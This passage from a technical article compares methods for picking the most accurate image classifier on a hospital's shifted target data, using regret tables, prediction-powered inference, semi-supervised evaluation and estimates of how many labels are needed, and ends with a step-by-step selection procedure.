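3. Blend these counts with a default table that assumes 50% accuracy in every class, so that the consensus doesn't count as certain.
4. Calculate each candidate's probability of being the most accurate, and select the candidate with the highest probability.

The largest part of the comparison uses DomainNet pictures in four styles: photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. Each of the 12 tasks has one style as the source and another as the target, with 200 candidate checkpoints. The table summarises the regrets, in percentage points:

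| Selection method | Mean regret | Worst regret | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 2.4 | 4.7 | 3 |
| Deep embedded validation | 17.5 | 49.3 | 0 |
| Lowest entropy | 4.4 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Nuclear norm | 4.9 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Agreement with the ensemble (EnsV) | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2 |
| CODA's prior | 1.1 | 4.8 | 6 |

Deep embedded validation calculates the loss on source images, giving more weight to those that look like target images. It did far worse than unweighted source accuracy. This may be because a few images with very large weights can dominate the weighted average.

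The nuclear norm result is uncertain because the supplement describes selecting the model with the smallest nuclear norm, while Deng and colleagues expect better models to have a larger one. The description may be a mistake, because the nuclear norm and lowest entropy have the same regret on seven of the 12 tasks. If the experiment actually used the largest norm, both methods would often select the same confident model, which would explain the match.

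The paper states that CODA's prior matched or beat the other methods on 20 of 26 tasks, but the printed results show 17. For ten of these, the only competitor was EnsV, and nine of the ten were ties.

### Why the winner changes

The order of the methods is very different on three tasks from WILDS. The table also gives the regret after labelling 50 target images, either at random or as CODA selects them, averaged over five runs:

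| Task | Source accuracy | EnsV | CODA's prior | 50 random labels | 50 labels, CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, mean of 12 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| iWildCam | 9.8 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 4.3 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Satellite images | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Source accuracy is useful for choosing a model when the models that do best on the source images also do best on the target images. This was nearly true for the satellite images but not for iWildCam. The WILDS tasks make source accuracy look worse than it usually is, because the researchers left out two tasks on which its regret was only 0.1 points.

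Ensemble methods need the candidates to make different mistakes. On Camelyon17, the 40 candidates are checkpoints from four training methods, so many of them probably share errors. The number of classes may matter too. Camelyon17 has only two labels, so two models that both misclassify a tissue patch give it the same wrong label. In iWildCam, two models that misclassify an animal can each give it any of 181 wrong labels, so their errors are less likely to form a majority.

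Confidence and class spread are less reliable indicators when training has targeted them. The DomainNet candidates came from ten algorithms that adapt a network to unlabelled target images. One of these, batch nuclear-norm maximisation, trains the network to increase the nuclear norm. The resulting network can have a high nuclear norm because of this training, even if its accuracy did not improve.

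### Labelling a few images

On Camelyon17, 50 random labels reduced the regret to half a point, far below that of any label-free method in the table. The labels come from the target images, so using them requires no assumption about the type of shift.

If a model is right on 80% of target images, the standard error of its accuracy on n random images is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). With 100 labels, this is 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points. With 400 labels, the margin is about 4 points, since halving it takes four times as many labels.

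Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than these margins suggest, because images that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference in accuracy. Suppose A alone is right on 7% of images and B alone on 3%, so A is 4 points more accurate. With 100 labels, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, compared with 5.7 if the hospital tested each model on a separate sample.

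A small random sample gives little information about rare classes. If 2% of scans show a tumour, a random sample of 100 scans includes two with tumours on average, and there is a 13% chance that it includes none. The hospital would need many more labels to estimate sensitivity. Patches from the same slide are also not independent, so the hospital should sample patients or slides before sampling patches.

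CODA usually needs fewer labels than random sampling. It selects the example whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. Across the 26 tasks, more than half of the time it found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels. But it can fail badly on unbalanced data. On a task that involves classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, CODA's regret after 100 labels was 56 points, compared with 2.9 for random sampling. CODA had overestimated how balanced the classes were and selected a model that gave every sentence the same label.

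### Prediction-powered inference

A hospital doesn't have to choose between a few labels and thousands of confidences. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to combine them: average the predictions on the unlabelled data, then use the labelled data to estimate and remove the bias. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply this to a classifier's accuracy. Let C_U be its average confidence on the unlabelled target images, and let C_L and A_L be its average confidence and accuracy on the labelled ones. The estimate is

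estimated accuracy = λ C_U + (A_L − λ C_L)

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the confidences count.

Suppose model B has an average confidence of 93% on 10,000 unlabelled scans. The hospital labels 100 randomly chosen scans, on which B's average confidence is 91% and its accuracy is 77%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 93 + (77 − 91) = 79%. This is the same calculation as the difference of confidences, except that the labelled images come from the target. Random sampling makes the expected overconfidence the same on the labelled and unlabelled scans, so the estimate is unbiased however miscalibrated the model is.

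The variance of the estimate is

λ² Var(confidence) / N + Var(correctness − λ × confidence) / n

for N unlabelled and n labelled images, where correctness is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With a very large N, the confidences help if they vary along with correctness. In the earlier example of ten scans with confidences from 0.54 to 0.99, perfect calibration would reduce the variance per label from 0.134 to 0.112. This is worth about 20% more labels. If overfitting has pushed every confidence close to 1, they hardly vary, and the labels do almost all the work.

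Setting λ to 1 can make the estimate less precise than one from the labels alone if confidence is only weakly related to correctness. A refined version chooses the λ that minimises the variance, so with large samples its estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone.

Boyeau and colleagues tested both versions on five ResNets, randomly splitting ImageNet validation photographs into labelled and unlabelled images 250 times. Using the confidences helped about as much as having 50% more labels, which would reduce a margin of 8 points to about 6.5. The photographs came from the source distribution, where confidence is usually more informative than after a shift, so a hospital might gain less. Labels from the developer's hospital cannot replace the hospital's own in this calculation, because the labelled and unlabelled images must come from the same distribution.

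### Semi-supervised evaluation

*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents SSME, a method that combines the scores of several classifiers. It treats each image as a point whose coordinates are the classifiers' scores. For example, tumour scans should form one cloud of points and normal scans another. SSME alternates between calculating how probable each class is for every unlabelled image and using those probabilities to re-estimate the shape of each cloud. Labelled images keep their true class throughout.

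Once the clouds are stable, SSME draws possible labels for the unlabelled images from these probabilities, calculates each classifier's accuracy, and averages over many draws. The same procedure gives the AUC or the expected calibration error.

With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME's accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method. Its advantage over using labels alone shrinks as the number of labels grows. SSME's error was 5.6 times smaller with 20 labels, 3.0 times smaller with 50 and 1.6 times smaller with 100.

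Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on hospital records, online comments, molecules and text, but not on images. In every test, the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same distribution. Unlike prediction-powered inference, SSME has no general guarantee of being unbiased. If a faded stain makes every classifier score some tumours like normal scans, SSME groups those tumours with the normal scans, and a sample of 20 labelled scans may include none of them.

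### How many labels a choice needs

Choosing the most accurate model can take fewer labels than measuring its accuracy. If every candidate gives an image the same label, that image cannot change their ranking. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, applied this to 108 comparisons between simple classifiers on nine tabular datasets. The candidates disagreed on 21% of the examples on average. Labelling only those examples was enough to identify the most accurate candidate in all 108 comparisons.

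Suppose models A and B sort 1,000 scans into two classes and disagree on 100 of them. Exactly one model is right on each of those 100. A is right on 70 and B on 30, so A is 4 percentage points more accurate overall. If the hospital labels the 100 scans in random order, B can no longer catch up once A has been right 51 times, which takes about 73 labels. If the hospital can accept a small risk of error, it can stop after 30 labels, when A has about a 99.5% chance of being ahead. A random sample of all the scans would need about 300 labels to include 30 disagreements.

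These labels don't show how accurate A is overall, because the scans on which the candidates disagree are usually harder than the others. They also can't reveal mistakes that all the candidates share.

The hospital needs far more labels if it plans to accept the model's confident predictions and send the rest to a doctor. Kuboyama evaluates this use with the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. It is the share of all images that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every possible cut-off for acceptance, so an error counts more if the model is more confident in it. Suppose two models make identical predictions for four scans and get one scan wrong. The AUGRC is 0.22 if the model is most confident about that scan and 0.03 if it is least confident about it. Lower is better, so the second model is preferable.

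Labelling the disagreements settled none of the 108 choices by AUGRC. Kuboyama also used all the labels to calculate the smallest set that would prove which candidate was best. This set averaged 56–57% of the examples. In 96 of the 108 comparisons, a lower limit on its size, calculated without labels, showed in advance that labelling 20% of the examples could not be enough.

The results for images were similar. Kuboyama took ten pretrained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers and compared three confidence scores for each, with the predictions fixed. Identifying the best score with certainty required between 68% and 91% of the 10,000 labels. Accepting any score whose AUGRC was within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%. A hospital that accepts some risk of a wrong choice could use fewer labels.

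### A procedure for choosing a model

The following steps assume that a hospital has several candidate models, some labelled source images and many unlabelled images of its own.

1. Hold out labelled source images that no candidate used in training. Use one part to fit temperatures and thresholds, and another to measure each candidate's source accuracy. Keep all images from the same patient in the same part.

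2. Check each candidate's calibration on the second part. Compare average confidence with accuracy overall and for each predicted class. If overconfidence still differs between candidates after temperature scaling, don't rank them by average confidence.

3. Simulate plausible shifts on the labelled images. A known change of scanner or stain suggests altering the images, while a different share of sick patients suggests resampling the classes. If the source data come from several hospitals, treat each in turn as the target, using candidates trained without it. Include combinations of changes. When Leest and colleagues combined a change in customers' behaviour with a database fault, two estimators that each allowed for only one kind of change missed the F1 score by 0.11 and 0.36. Assuming no change in performance missed it by only 0.06.

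4. Compare the indicators by regret. On each simulated dataset, let every indicator select a candidate, and record both the mean and the worst regret. Include source accuracy and random choice as baselines, and discard any indicator that does not beat them. Fix all settings, including whether a high or low value is better, before looking at any target labels.

5. Apply the remaining indicators to the real target images. If they select different candidates, label a random sample of the images on which those candidates disagree. If they all select the same one, this is reassuring only if the indicators use different information, since several measures of confidence can share the same error.

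6. Label a separate random sample of all the target images, and use prediction-powered inference to estimate the chosen model's accuracy. With 100 labels the margin will be up to about 8 points, so a hospital that requires an accuracy of at least 75% could not yet rely on an estimate of 80%. With 400 labels, it could.
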